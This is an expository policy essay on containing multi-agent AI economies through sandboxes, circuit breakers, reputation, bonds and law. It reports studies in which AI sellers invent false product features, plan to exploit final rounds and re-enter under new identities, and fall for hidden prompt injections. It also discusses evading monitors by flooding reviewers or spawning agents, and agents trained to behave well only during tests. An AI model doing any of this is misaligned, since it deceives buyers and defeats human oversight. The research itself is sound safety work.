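The design also divides the economy into sub-markets. An agent in a market for running code would have to go through a slower, monitored gateway to call an agent in a market for data. In a single market of 1,000 agents, 499,500 pairs can contact each other directly. If those agents are split into ten markets of 100, only 49,500 pairs can, and the other 90% or so would have to use a gateway.

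Restricting each agent's contacts should slow the growth of a patchwork AGI, which depends on combining different skills, but it would also slow useful combinations. It is less effective against the general agents of late 2026. Many of them can write code and analyse data themselves, so the market would have to restrict their tools too.

Capability caps restrict a group of agents that is gaining abilities or resources too quickly. When a monitor raises an alarm, the market's operator could quarantine the group and limit its computing power. This quota has to cover everything an owner runs, or the owner could get around it by creating more agents. The operator would also have to keep lowering the quota. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a group with a fixed quota could do 27 times as much work after three years.

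Circuit breakers are automatic rules that slow or stop activity. The mildest would raise one agent's transaction costs or limit how many requests it can make. A stronger one would do the same to a whole sub-market, and the strongest would pause all non-essential activity until overseers had identified and contained the problem. Somebody would have to decide in advance what counts as essential. If hospitals used agents to order medicine, for example, a complete stop could harm patients.

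### The leakage problem

An agent economy is valuable because it can affect the real world, but every channel that lets it do so can also carry harm. Tomašev and colleagues call this the leakage problem. In a simple model, a channel is worth opening only if

v > qL

where v is the benefit each time an agent uses it, q is the chance of a serious accident and L is the cost of that accident. Suppose a channel saves $5 per use but has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $10 million loss. The expected loss is $10, so the channel should stay closed. A check that prevents 80% of accidents would reduce the expected loss to $2, making the channel worthwhile if the check costs less than $3. In practice nobody knows q for a new kind of network, and it could change whenever the agents get better models.

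Incoming information is risky too. Wang and Saxena (2026, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*) gave three language models four real hoaxes that had moved stock prices, and each model sold its shares in response to at least one. The hoaxes originally came from a hacked news account, fake verified accounts and a press-release service, so a gateway that checked only the source would probably have let them all through.

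A good sandbox can make agents more useful, because they need to ask permission less often for what they do inside it. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reported that a sandbox cut permission requests from Claude Code by 84%. Skipping these requests is safe only if the sandbox is set up correctly.

### How much people can check

Suppose the agents in a market take a million actions a day and the system sends 1% of them to people for review. If each review takes two minutes, the 10,000 reviews take about 333 hours, enough to occupy 42 people for eight hours without breaks. Sending 10% would require more than 400 people.

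Tired reviewers also miss things. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes at first but becomes less reliable after a certain number of reviews:

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × reviews beyond capacity)

With a capacity of 50 reviews, sending every action to the reviewer let 39% of the dangerous ones through, while sending 72% of actions let only 22% through, even though some dangerous actions skipped review. In the example above, each of the 42 people would do about 240 reviews a day and, by Turan's formula, catch about 43% of the dangerous actions they saw. These results follow from the assumption about fatigue, which Turan did not test on people.

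An attacker could exploit this fatigue. Turan hid one malicious action among 50 harmless ones and tested a system that sent most routine actions to a reviewer with a capacity of 25. The system let the malicious action through 40% of the time. A highly capable network might flood its reviewers in the same way, or try to manipulate them.

There is some evidence that real users stop checking what their agents do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them, including 80 where users had let the agent act without asking. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, one participant described refusing several requests, after which the agent tried another approach. A refusal therefore has to block the outcome as well as the particular action.

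Tomašev and colleagues suggest having AI overseers flag suspicious activity and a second automated system put it on hold, so that people see only the hardest cases. If the automated systems settled 95% of the 10,000 cases, people would have to review the other 500. These would take longer, and at half an hour each they would still require 250 hours of work a day. People would also never see the mistakes that the automated systems missed.

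### Evidence from trading halts

US stock markets have had circuit breakers since 1988, and their history shows how hard it is to choose a threshold. In October 1997, a fall of about 4.5% stopped trading, and a further fall closed the market for the day. Regulators decided the thresholds were too low and raised them. In the flash crash of 2010, the market fell about 9% without reaching the new 10% threshold. Trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%. A 20% fall closes the market for the day.

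The 7% rule stopped trading four times in March 2020. The exchanges' *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concluded that the halts calmed the market without causing harm. The exchanges were judging their own system, and they couldn't observe what would have happened without it. They also found that CME, a linked futures exchange, halted trading by hand about a minute late, and that traders exchanged around 4,400 contracts in the meantime. Agents could do far more in a minute, so linked agent markets would need to stop together automatically.

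A trading halt can also encourage the behaviour it is meant to prevent. Investors who fear being unable to sell may rush to sell first, pushing the price towards the threshold, which economists call the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) predicted this effect with a mathematical model. It also found that prices became more volatile as the market approached a halt, using futures data from 2013 to 2020 (described in Vereckey, *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*). China adopted a 5% threshold in January 2016 and abolished it after the market triggered it on two of the first four days.

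However, the World Federation of Exchanges, an industry group, found that traders held back just before the halts of March 2020. *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (Sifat and Mohamad, 2020) lists 21 studies that found the effect and 12 that did not. It concludes that there is no consensus, partly because most studies can't show how traders would have behaved without a circuit breaker.

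If the effect is real, agents could make it worse, because they can react to an approaching halt much faster than people can. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* suggests that a volatility-based trigger would cause less of a rush than a price-based one. Hiding the exact threshold, which Tomašev and colleagues recommend to prevent evasion, might also help.

### Circuit breakers for trading agents

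Wang and Saxena tested circuit breakers designed for agents. They first measured how three language models, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, traded a holding of 300 shares. When the models saw a fake report that the company was under investigation, DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time and Luna sold 77% of the time. When the models sold, they usually sold everything. The researchers then simulated a market for one stock with up to 800 agents that traded as the models had.

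With 400 agents, the fake report caused a crash in every run. The researchers also included a version of the pause that US exchanges apply to single large stocks. It starts when the price stays at a limit 5% from its recent average for 15 seconds. The pause never started in 300 runs with the fake report, presumably because the average fell along with the price.

They then tried two other controls. When the price fell unusually sharply within one minute, a fast freeze stopped new orders for ten minutes, without waiting for any model to respond. Loss limits stopped an agent from trading once it had lost 3% of the value of a full holding. The table shows the average deepest fall in price with 400 agents that behaved like DeepSeek.

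| Control | Fake report | Large sale | Crash from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents present | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents, no controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Agents, fast freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents, loss limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |

The freeze almost eliminated the agents' effect, but it also stopped trading an average of 0.6 times an hour when the market was calm. When the researchers made agents sell at the 3% loss limit instead of just stopping, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 shocks, because each sale pushed other agents over their own limits.

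This is good evidence that circuit breakers for agents should be fast and operate outside the model, although the simulation had only one stock and very simple agents. It is less clear that they would work against a patchwork AGI, because a group of agents could develop a dangerous skill without any immediate sign of trouble like a falling price.

### Who could impose a sandbox

The operator of a directed swarm can put all of its agents in a sandbox, but nobody can do this to all the agents that already use the open internet. A provider of closed models could refuse to serve agents outside an approved market, but the agents' owners could switch to open models. Banks and payment companies could block purchases by unapproved agents, which would prevent some harm but wouldn't stop agents from exchanging information. Governments could make it illegal to trade with unregistered agents, but owners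 might then move their agents to countries with weaker rules.

A sandbox could also attract agents by being a better place to do business. Suppose an agent can trade only on its own side of the boundary, access to every trading partner is worth V, and following the sandbox's rules costs c. If a share s of the partners is inside, joining pays when

sV − c > (1 − s)V

which means that s must be greater than ½ + c/(2V). If the rules cost a fifth of V, at least 60% of partners must already be inside. Agents could all stay outside even if their owners would prefer a world in which everyone joined. A government or a few large companies might have to move first.

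The necessary infrastructure is also incomplete. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) reviewed Agentverse, a platform where agents can find and pay one another. The platform had a simple star rating but no "Know Your Agent" checks like those banks make on their customers.

### Prototypes from 2026

Researchers have built several small sandboxes. The closest to the proposed design is *WeClawArena* (2026), which gives each user's agent a private workspace and sends all messages and tool use through one recorded gateway. *Diagon* (2026) is a closed labour market in which agents can't do their own tasks and must hire others through sealed bids. At regular intervals it removes the poorest agent and copies the richest, so researchers can study which strategies spread. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) simulates markets with unstable prices and fraudulent sellers. In its tests, special agents for steadying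 prices and spotting fraud helped but still failed in harder conditions, while training the agents further worked better.

These prototypes show that researchers can build the market, the gateway and the records. But they are test environments with little or no effect on the outside world, so they leave the leakage problem unsolved. A harder test would let agents control something real but limited. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a university's energy grid or a city's delivery vehicles, under a regulatory sandbox (a legal arrangement for supervised trials). Researchers could use such a pilot to measure how often harmful actions get through the gateway, and how many decisions people can review before they start missing harmful ones.

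## Market rules that make agents accountable

A sandbox limits where agents can trade, but an agent can still lie or do bad work inside it. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose rules that would make cheating unprofitable. Every agent would have an identity tied to a legal owner and a reputation that fake accounts can't inflate. Agents would hold safety certificates and post bonds before risky jobs. They would also pay a small tax on each interaction and fees for harmful side effects. AI judges would decide whether an agent had fulfilled its contracts. Experiments with AI agents provide the clearest evidence for reputation and bonds, while the case for the other rules rests mostly on analogy with human markets.

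### A market without these rules

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, simulated a market where up to 100 agents shopped for customers among 300 businesses, each with its own agent. A customer might want a particular Mexican dish and outdoor seating. The customer valued a meal that met every requirement at twice the average price, and any other meal at nothing.

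When the search tool gave agents the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. Agents did worse when they had to search for themselves. Raising the number of search results from three to 100 reduced customers' total benefit by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

Agents also accepted the first offer 60% to 100% of the time, so a business could gain more by replying quickly than by cutting its price. The market could hold offers and release them together, but the study didn't test this.

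Some businesses in the study advertised fake awards or reviews, or hid instructions in their descriptions telling agents to choose them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tactics, but GPT-4o often sent all its payments to businesses that used hidden instructions. Newer models may resist better. Because the market had no ratings or refunds, the study shows problems that accountability rules would have to solve but doesn't test how well those rules work.

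### Identity

Each agent would have a cryptographic key, listed in a directory that links the key to a person or company. The agent would sign its messages with the key so that others can check who sent them. Agents created by other agents would have to be registered too. Otherwise an owner could have a registered agent create an unregistered one to cheat.

A dishonest owner could still register through a shell company, steal a key or rent one from someone with a clean record. Identifying the owner doesn't settle who is responsible, either. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that the law rarely holds people liable for acts they could not have foreseen, and an owner may have told the agent only to "go make $1 million". They also consider making agents legal persons, with assets that a court could seize. A court would recover little from an agent that had only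 $50.

The evidence for this registration rule comes from human markets, which depend on company registers and identity documents. This evidence is a weaker guide to how well registration would work for agents, because an owner can create thousands of them in an afternoon.

### Reputation

A market usually can't check every claim a seller makes, so it has to rely on customers' complaints, some of which are mistaken. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed a reputation rule for this situation and tested it on AI merchants that wrote listings for products from real catalogues. Under competitive pressure, 63% to 80% of the features they added were false, even though the merchants had been instructed to be honest. AI buyers preferred a listing with false features to an honest one at least 80% of the time.

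The rule lowers a seller's reputation by

penalty = c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

where r is the seller's current reputation, from zero to one, and D is the complaint rate. The rule forgives complaints up to τ, which is slightly above the rate an honest seller would receive by mistake, and c and λ set how severe the penalty is. In the experiments τ was about 7.5% and λ about 3.6. A seller with a 7% complaint rate would lose nothing. At 12%, a seller with a perfect reputation would lose 4.6 times as much as one with a reputation near zero. The penalty rises with reputation because Yang and colleagues assume that customers check trusted sellers less, so each complaint stands for more lies.

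Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 91% under a penalty that counted every complaint and 96% under three standard reputation systems. But the penalty alone barely changed the merchants' behaviour. They became much more honest only when their software reminded them, after their rating fell, to reconsider what they had changed. When the reminder stayed in memory, the share of false features fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two models that lied most, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two.

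This is a problem for any rule that relies on incentives, because a market usually can't add reminders to other companies' agents. The penalty can still protect buyers by sending dishonest sellers fewer customers. The complaints in the study also came from an equation, so it doesn't show how well the rule would work if some were fake.

Reputation has less effect on an agent that is about to leave the market. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) questioned GPT-4o sellers in a market with ratings. All of them planned to take advantage of the final rounds, when a bad rating could no longer hurt them, and about 63% showed an intention to return under a new identity. Tying each agent's identity to a legal owner would make that harder.

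*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists other ways to cheat. An agent can accept only easy jobs, or hire a competitor and falsely report that it failed. The paper suggests replacing a single reputation score with signed credentials for particular skills. A buyer would then have to decide which issuers to trust, since fake accounts could issue credentials to one another. A good reputation also doesn't rule out tacit collusion, because sellers can keep prices high while delivering what they promised.

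### Bonds

A bond is money that an agent deposits before a job and loses if it cheats. Suppose cheating gains the agent g if nobody notices, and the market detects it with probability p and takes the bond B. Cheating loses money on average when

pB > (1 − p)g

If g is $1,000 and p is 0.1, the bond must exceed $9,000. If better detection raises p to 0.5, a bond just over $1,000 is enough.

Large bonds favour large companies. At an interest rate of 10% a year, tying up $9,000 for a week costs about $17, which a big company would hardly notice. A small developer with 50 jobs in progress would need $450,000 and might not be able to borrow it. Honest agents can also lose their bonds by mistake. If the market wrongly takes the bond from 1% of them, their expected loss is $90 per job.

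One remedy is to limit new agents to small jobs. If an agent can gain at most $100 by cheating, a bond of just over $900 is enough even when p is 0.1. The agent could then earn a reputation that qualifies it for larger jobs with smaller bonds, although an agent that plans to cheat later could do the same. A third party could also guarantee the bond for a fee, as an insurer would.

Lei and colleagues tested bonds with GPT-4o agents as both buyers and sellers. A seller earned $4 on an honest high-quality product, $1 on an honest low-quality one and $6 by selling low quality as high. In one version of the market, sellers could back a claim of high quality with an $8 bond. After delivery, the buyer could pay $1 to challenge the claim. A seller caught lying kept the sale price but lost the bond, for a net loss of $2. Lying about a bonded product therefore paid less than honest high quality if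 buyers challenged more than a quarter of the lies:

6 − 8p < 4, so p > 0.25

Averaged over five runs of each version, counterfeit sales fell from 45.8 with ratings alone to 14.0 with ratings and bonds. Total sales rose, and the counterfeit share fell from about 13% to 3%. Sellers' profits rose by about a third, and buyers' benefit nearly doubled.

Bonds worked less well when sellers were told in messages that they were in a price war. Counterfeit sales then averaged 8.0 with bonds and 9.8 without, a difference well within the variation between runs. When the messages were about higher platform fees instead, there were no counterfeit sales with bonds.

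This is good evidence that bonds can change what AI sellers do, but the test made detection easy. Buyers learned the true quality of every product after delivery, and every justified challenge succeeded. With open-ended work, a buyer may not know for months whether advice was bad or software had a hidden flaw, and by then the market may have returned the bond.

### Fees and interaction taxes

An agent can also do harm without cheating anyone, for example by using up a shared resource. Economists' usual remedy is a Pigouvian tax, a charge equal to the harm that an action does to others. If one agent fills a shared database with near-copies of existing entries, other agents' searches become slower and less accurate. Tomašev and colleagues propose applying such a tax to each new entry, based on how closely its meaning matches that of entries already verified. An agent would pay a lot to add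 an entry that is 95% redundant and little to add one that is new and verifiable.

Suppose a redundant entry adds a thousandth of a cent to the cost of each search, and other agents will search the database a million times. The entry then costs them $10 in total. An agent that gains $1 from the entry would add it if entries were free, but not if the fee were $10.

The easiest way to get around such a fee is to make things up. False information often looks new, so an agent that invented a company's sales figures could pay less than one that confirmed the real ones. The market would have to verify entries as well as compare them. Tomašev and colleagues also accept that repetition is sometimes useful. A second laboratory's confirmation of a drug trial, for instance, may closely match the first result and still be worth having.

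Another proposal is a tiny tax on each interaction, modelled on proposals to tax financial transactions. Agents can send messages almost for free, so it costs them little to wear down a negotiating partner or probe a system for weaknesses. A tax of a tenth of a cent per message would add $1,000 to the cost of sending a million probing messages, but only five cents to a purchase that took 50 messages.

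But the tax would also fall on useful messages, including those that agents send to check one another's work. Companies could avoid it by moving more agents inside their own systems, where messages would be untaxed and harder for outsiders to see. A $1,000 tax bill would not deter somebody who expected to steal $1 million.

### Certificates and adverse selection

Safety checks take time and money, so a careful agent may have to charge more than a careless one. If buyers can't tell the two apart, the careful agent can go out of business. Economists call this adverse selection. George Akerlof's example was the used-car market, where bad cars ("lemons") drive out good ones.

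Suppose a job costs a careful agent $12 and a careless one $7. Buyers would pay $14 for careful work and $8 for careless work. If half the agents are careful but buyers can't tell which, they will pay at most $11, the average of the two values. Careful agents would lose at least $1 a job, so they leave, and the most buyers will pay falls to $8. A certificate that buyers trust would let careful agents charge up to $14 and stay in the market.

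*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) simulated this process. Agents could pay to become 92% reliable instead of 55%, and could advertise whatever they liked. Half of them paid at first. Without verification, almost all stopped within a few rounds, and the market's reliability fell to 55%. False advertising nearly disappeared once it cost more than the 0.37 it gained, which is the difference between the two reliabilities. The agents were simple programs that followed whatever strategy paid best at the time, so the simulation illustrates the theory but doesn't show that language models would behave the same way. The merchants that Yang and colleagues studied responded to lost sales only after a reminder.

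A certificate also describes an agent only as it was when it was tested. An owner could switch to a cheaper model afterwards, or train the agent to behave well only during tests. Regular retesting would help, but its cost would again fall most heavily on small developers. A certifier that relies on fees from owners may be reluctant to fail their agents.

Tomašev and colleagues worry that poorer users could end up buying unchecked work because they can't afford anything else. They recommend compulsory checks for some tasks, such as payments and handling health data. This would also help with adverse selection, because a careless agent could no longer undercut a careful one by skipping those checks.

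### Contracts settled by AI judges

A smart contract is a program that holds a payment and releases it when certain conditions are met. It can easily check whether a file arrived before a deadline, but not whether a market report is good. For work like the report, Tomašev and colleagues suggest having an AI judge read the work and the contract and return a pass or a fail.

An agent could try to fool the judge by hiding instructions in the work, as some businesses did to shoppers in Magentic Marketplace. The judge might also share the agent's blind spots, especially if both use the same model. Tomašev and colleagues want independent bodies to supply the judges and test them strictly.

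*Intelligent AI Delegation* adds a way to appeal. Under the contract, the work counts as acceptable unless the customer objects within a set period and posts a bond as large as the agent's. If software can't settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides who loses the money. The matching bond discourages frivolous complaints, but it could discourage fair ones too. In the earlier example, a customer who had lost $1,000 would have to put up more than $9,000 to complain.

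Another option is to have several agents check the work and to reward those that agree with the majority. This rewards them for predicting one another's answers, which may be wrong, especially since leading models make many of the same mistakes.

### Responsibility along a chain

Agents often hire other agents, which makes it harder to say who should be held responsible for a mistake. Suppose a shop's agent, A, hires agent B to prepare a contract in French, and B hires agent C to check the law. A has no agreement with C and may not know that C exists.

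Under the proposal in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, responsibility follows the contracts:

1. C does its part, and B checks it.
2. B adds C's part to its own and sends A the finished contract, with a signed record of the check.
3. A checks B's work, and also checks that B verified C's.
4. If C's mistake costs the shop $5,000, A claims the money from B, and B claims it from C.

B is still liable when C is at fault. If C posted a bond of only $500 and has no other money, B loses the remaining $4,500, so B has a good reason to choose C carefully. But if B can't pay either, the shop bears the loss. The signed record shows who approved the work, but it doesn't show whether they checked it properly.

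In a long chain of agents, the user can't be expected to check every agent. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose "liability firebreaks", points where an agent must either accept full responsibility for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the user for new authority. This should keep responsibility from getting lost. Tests by Srinivasan and colleagues give the idea some support, since teams of agents caught more sepsis cases when one agent was responsible for the whole program. However, those agents all worked for one employer and had no contracts or money at stake.

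Errors also build up along a chain. In the lemons simulation, a chain of five agents that were each right 55% of the time was right only about 5% of the time. With the proposed safeguards, including a check at every step, the chain was right more than 80% of the time. Without checks, a chain of five agents that were each right 92% of the time would be right about 66% of the time, so the checks matter as well as the quality of the agents.

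Contracts are less useful when the user intends harm, because each agent could fulfil its contract by doing a harmless-looking part of a dangerous project.

### Dividing scarce resources by auction

Even a market without cheating can be unfair if some people have much more money or better agents than others. *Virtual Agent Economies* suggests an auction based on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's work. Every user receives the same amount of a special currency, and their agents bid with it for shared resources such as computing time or access to data. The result is fair in Dworkin's sense if it passes the envy test, meaning nobody would rather have another person's resources and leftover currency than their own.

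Suppose Ana and Ben each receive 100 credits. Ana values a night of computing time at 70 credits and access to a medical database at 30, while Ben values them at 40 and 60. If their agents bid exactly these amounts and the winner pays its own bid, Ana gets the computing time and has 30 credits left, and Ben gets the database and has 40 left. Counting leftover credits, each values their own share at 100 and the other's at 70, so neither would swap.

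Now suppose Ben has a better agent, which works out that Ana will bid only 30 for the database. It bids 31 and keeps 69 credits. Ben's share is now worth 99 to Ana, slightly less than her own share, so the result still passes the envy test. But Ben goes into the next auction with more than twice as many credits as Ana. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that equal budgets may not cancel out the advantage of a more capable agent. They also note that people who have no agent, or don't want one in the market, would need another way to take part.

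The auction also depends on each person having only one budget. Someone with ten fake accounts would start with 1,000 credits. To prevent this, Tomašev and colleagues suggest proof of personhood, which confirms that each account belongs to a different human. This could involve an iris scan or a network of people who vouch for one another. Proof of personhood wouldn't stop people from selling their credits or renting out their accounts, and those who most needed the money would have the strongest reason to do so.

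## Oversight and law for capability that no single model has

Market rules apply only to agents that join the market, so governments also need powers over agents outside it. Existing laws on advanced AI mostly place duties on the developers of individual models. When a network's abilities come from many models with different owners, these laws might not require anyone to test for those abilities.

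### Which models the law covers

It is hard to know how dangerous a model will be before anyone has tested it, so lawmakers use the computation that went into training it as a rough guide. A common estimate is

C = 6ND

where C is the number of arithmetic operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10^24 operations.

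The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The model's provider must then evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. Providers of smaller general-purpose models mainly have to provide documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and may consider which tools the model can use when deciding.

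A company that modifies someone else's model can become the provider of a new one. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest that this happens when the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Connecting a model to other agents takes no training, so by this test it doesn't make a company the provider of a new model, however capable the combined system is.

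The American state laws have a higher threshold. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. New York's RAISE Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *AN ACT to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same threshold. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

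| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Over 10^25 operations | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 |
| Revenue that brings extra duties | No such test | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
| Time to report a serious incident | Without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Start date | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

Under both state laws, any developer above the computation threshold must publish basic information about its model and report critical safety incidents. Developers with revenue over $500 million must also publish a safety framework and regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. In New York, a first violation can now cost a developer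 up to $1 million and a repeat violation up to $3 million, according to MoFo's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The state originally planned penalties ten times as large.

All three laws count the computation used to train a model, not to run it. A model therefore has the same legal status whether one copy is answering a question or 10,000 copies are working on a proof.

### Ten models below the threshold

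Suppose ten unconnected companies, each with revenue of $60 million, train a 70-billion-parameter model apiece like the one above and sell an agent that runs on it. A security consultancy asks its orchestrator to test the software that controls a water utility's pumps, and the orchestrator hires all ten agents through an online marketplace. Some find a previously unknown flaw and others write code to exploit it. One then runs the code on the live system instead of a test copy, and a city loses its water supply. A single model that could do all this would alarm any regulator, but none of the ten could have done it alone.

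In the EU, all ten developers are providers of general-purpose models, so they must document their models but don't have to evaluate them for systemic risk. Training the ten models took 6.3 × 10^25 operations in total, about six times the threshold for requiring evaluation, but the threshold applies to each model separately. If each model had taken 5 × 10^25 operations, all ten developers would have had to evaluate their models, though perhaps not in this combination.

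**The consultancy in the EU.** The AI Act also regulates AI systems, which can contain several models. The consultancy assembled the agents and put them to work, so a regulator might treat it as the provider of one system. If that system was high-risk, the consultancy would have to manage its risks, keep logs, provide for human oversight and test the whole system. High-risk status depends largely on a system's intended purpose. The Act lists safety components for water supply as high-risk, but its preamble excludes components meant solely for cybersecurity, so a tool for security testing would probably not be high-risk.

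The consultancy is also a deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system in its work. If the system is high-risk, the consultancy must follow the instructions for using it, assign competent people to oversee it, keep its logs for at least six months and report serious incidents. Otherwise, it has none of these duties. The duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as water supply.

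In the US, none of the ten developers has any duties under SB 53 or the RAISE Act. SB 53 encourages voluntary incident reports about smaller models, but only from companies that also have a model above the threshold.

A lawyer could argue that the network is a model, because both state laws define an AI model as an "engineered or machine-based system". Even then, the total computation in this example would be below the 10^26 threshold. Larger models could bring the total above it, but the laws also require that the model was "trained on a broad data set", and nobody trained the network as a whole. New York's definition of a person includes a "group of persons acting in concert", which might stop companies from avoiding the law by splitting one training run among themselves. That wording would be hard to apply to companies that trained separate models and had no contact with one another.

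The result would be different if one of the agents ran on a model above the threshold. Both laws exclude harm that such a model causes in combination with other software, but only if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm". The involvement of nine other models would not by itself exempt the developer from its duties. The water failure would still have to meet the laws' definition of catastrophic before the developer had to report it on that ground.

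Ordinary laws on contracts, negligence and computer misuse still apply, so somebody would probably be liable for the failure, and the utility could sue the consultancy. In the EU, the utility would also have to report a serious disruption under cybersecurity law, so a regulator would hear about it. But no one had a clear duty to test the ten agents together beforehand, or to tell a regulator afterwards what the combination could do. This gap would be wider if the agents had found one another without a consultancy, because the whole system would have no obvious provider.

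### What the federal bills would reach

American politicians and advocates already cite groups of AI agents as a reason for Congress to act. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), Senator Adam Schiff warned that developers were losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents". In a letter to the Senate, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations cited "this summer's wave of multi-agent AI incidents" (ARI, 2026). But they mainly requested binding standards for advanced AI and independent evaluations of advanced models and their development.

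*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal proposals, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release.

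These bills would regulate directed swarms better than open networks. Under the SAFE AI Act, evaluators inside a company like OpenAI could presumably see a swarm of 10,000 agents at work. The government could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight" and limit how fast the company's AI gains capabilities. But if the tests cover only models, improving the orchestrator would not trigger a new test.

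The proposal most relevant to the ten small companies is the SAFE AI Act's liability rule, which would hold developers responsible for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The rule would help only if it covered small developers as well as frontier ones. Even then, the city would have to show which models had caused the harm. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

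A separate bill, described in the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. This would be useful for a swarm with one owner, but the ten companies' models would probably not be powerful enough for the bill to cover them.

### Regulating companies instead of models

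In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that governments should regulate the companies that develop the most advanced AI rather than individual models. A law might cover companies that spend more than a certain amount a year on AI research and development. It could address how these companies handle security, internal use and risk in all their work, including work that never leads to a released model.

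This approach suits a directed swarm because a company that spends billions on AI would have the same duties whether it built one large model or linked thousands of small ones. The approach would also avoid regulating a university that trained a large model but had few resources to do anything dangerous with it.

The state laws already move partly in this direction by giving extra duties to companies with high revenue. The original FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, also set requirements according to developers' size. One of its sponsors said it focused on a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

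But a limit based on company size doesn't cover the ten-model case. The ten companies' combined revenue of $600 million exceeds the $500 million limit, but California and New York add up revenue only for companies under common control. Lowering the limit to $60 million would cover the ten, along with many companies whose agents do nothing dangerous.

California may change the definitions in SB 53, which requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The legislature also acknowledged that smaller companies' models could pose catastrophic risks in future and might require new legislation. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) lists the choice of which companies to cover among the decisions that will shape for years how California manages risks.

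The department has to favour definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify and that companies can apply before training. A test based on what a network can do would meet none of these criteria. Its result would depend on which agents joined the network later, which no developer can know in advance.

### Duties on orchestrators and platforms

Another option is to regulate whoever brings the agents together. In the example, the consultancy's orchestrator had the whole plan, and the marketplace knew which agents it had hired. Each developer might have known only that its agent was reading documentation or writing a small piece of code.

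A law could require the operator of an orchestrator to check the whole plan before starting work that might affect essential services, keep a record of every delegated task, and be able to stop all of them. These rules would have required the consultancy to keep its test away from the live pumps. A marketplace could have lighter duties, such as checking who its customers are and reporting suspicious combinations of jobs. The EU's Digital Services Act set a precedent by making online platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU assess the risks their services create for society.

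Having marketplaces check agents could also be cheaper than regulating every agent. Suppose compliance costs $200,000 a year for each of 10,000 small companies that sell agents. The total would be $2 billion, and a company with $2 million in revenue would spend a tenth of it on compliance. If 20 marketplaces each spent $5 million a year on checks instead, the total would be $100 million.

Regulating orchestrators is hard because anyone can run one. A law that covered all of them would apply to a student using three agents to plan a holiday, while a law that covered only large ones would miss a small group with a dangerous plan. Agents can also find one another through public directories and trade without a marketplace. A sensible rule might depend on the kind of task, with strict duties for an orchestrator of any size that can reach water systems or order dangerous chemicals.

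Such duties need common technical standards, because without them a marketplace could not follow a task from one company's agent to another's. In February 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative to support industry standards, open protocols and research on agents' security and identity. Singapore had published a governance framework for agentic AI the month before. Both are voluntary, but a law can give companies a reason to follow voluntary standards. SB 53, for instance, requires large developers to explain how they incorporate national and international standards into their safety frameworks.

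### Who pays when a group causes harm

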